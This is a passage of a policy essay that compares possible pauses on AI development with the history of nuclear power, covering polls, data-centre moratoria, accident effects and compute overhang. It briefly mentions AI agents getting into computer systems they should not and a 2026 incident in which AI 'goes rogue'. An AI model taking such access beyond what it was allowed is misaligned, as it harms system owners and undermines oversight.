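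Trump supports building more data centres and could veto a moratorium. A law on who pays is more likely and could make data centres more acceptable to their neighbours. Reactor owners had no such simple remedy, because their opponents objected to the danger as well as the cost.

### Accidents and public opinion

Many people expect a serious accident to turn the public against AI. Heninger cites Germany, where the government closed its reactors in response to the Fukushima accident on another continent. He notes that such reactions can be decisive without being well considered. In the United States, however, reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, and France kept building reactors after both that accident and Chernobyl. An accident seems to do the most damage to a technology that already has strong opponents or weak finances.

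Many Americans are already sceptical of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think the pace of AI development is too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half say the same about competing with China. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

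Reactors were more popular before Three Mile Island than AI is now, with about two in three Americans in favor of building more. An AI accident would therefore turn fewer people against the technology, but it could make those who are mildly worried treat the subject as urgent. Concern about AI does not amount to support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

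The incidents of 2026 give a first indication of how politicians respond. After a July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hawley began an investigation of OpenAI and asked experts at a Senate hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". His call for a data-centre moratorium came four months later, and Newsweek links it to Republican election losses and anger over electricity prices. All the polls cited above date from after the July incident, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

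Local officials have given similar reasons for their moratoria, citing electricity, water, noise and land but seldom the behaviour of AI models. Households see their electricity bills every month, but most people never notice when an AI agent gets into a computer system it should not. An accident that killed people or cut off their power would be a much better test of the comparison with Three Mile Island.

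### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Suppose governments paused AI for ten years and then lifted the ban. If chips kept improving at the rate Belrose gives, companies could suddenly buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money (2^(10/2.5) = 16). Their models might then improve very quickly, leaving researchers little time to find and fix problems. People who write about AI call this stored-up potential an overhang.

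For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good examples. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and when drivers began using them in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years.

He suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors leave a field they think has no future, and skilled people leave more slowly but are harder to win back. A pause would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips might improve more slowly. If the pause halved their rate of progress, the gain after ten years would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold.

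Heninger also points to nuclear power. Reactor costs were falling in the mid-1960s, and extending that trend to the present would make reactors about a million times cheaper than they are. Even enthusiasts hope only that relaxing the rules would cut costs tenfold. This is weak evidence about AI. The early trend included plants that manufacturers sold at a loss, and Heninger accepts that the trend would probably have ended anyway. The concrete, steel and skilled labour in a reactor also did not get steadily cheaper while construction was paused. A reader of the AI Impacts blog made the related objection that progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

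The loss of skills, which contributed to the faulty welds at Flamanville, is a better lesson from reactors. AI companies would also lose experienced people in a slowdown, but they would probably recover faster. Much of what they know is in code and trained models, which they could keep and reuse. People can practise building a large reactor only by building one, but AI researchers can practise on small models in a few days.

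A government could reduce the jump by lifting a pause gradually. If it doubled the allowed computation every year, developers would take nearly seven years to use up a sixteenfold gain, because chips would keep improving. Belrose doubts that politicians would follow such a schedule and expects the end of a pause to be rushed or haphazard.

A moratorium on data centres would also limit the jump, since companies would have fewer places to run large numbers of new chips when the pause ended. This would partly answer Belrose's criticism that most pause proposals leave out hardware. But the moratorium would work only if other countries stopped building too, because developers could otherwise rent computing power abroad.
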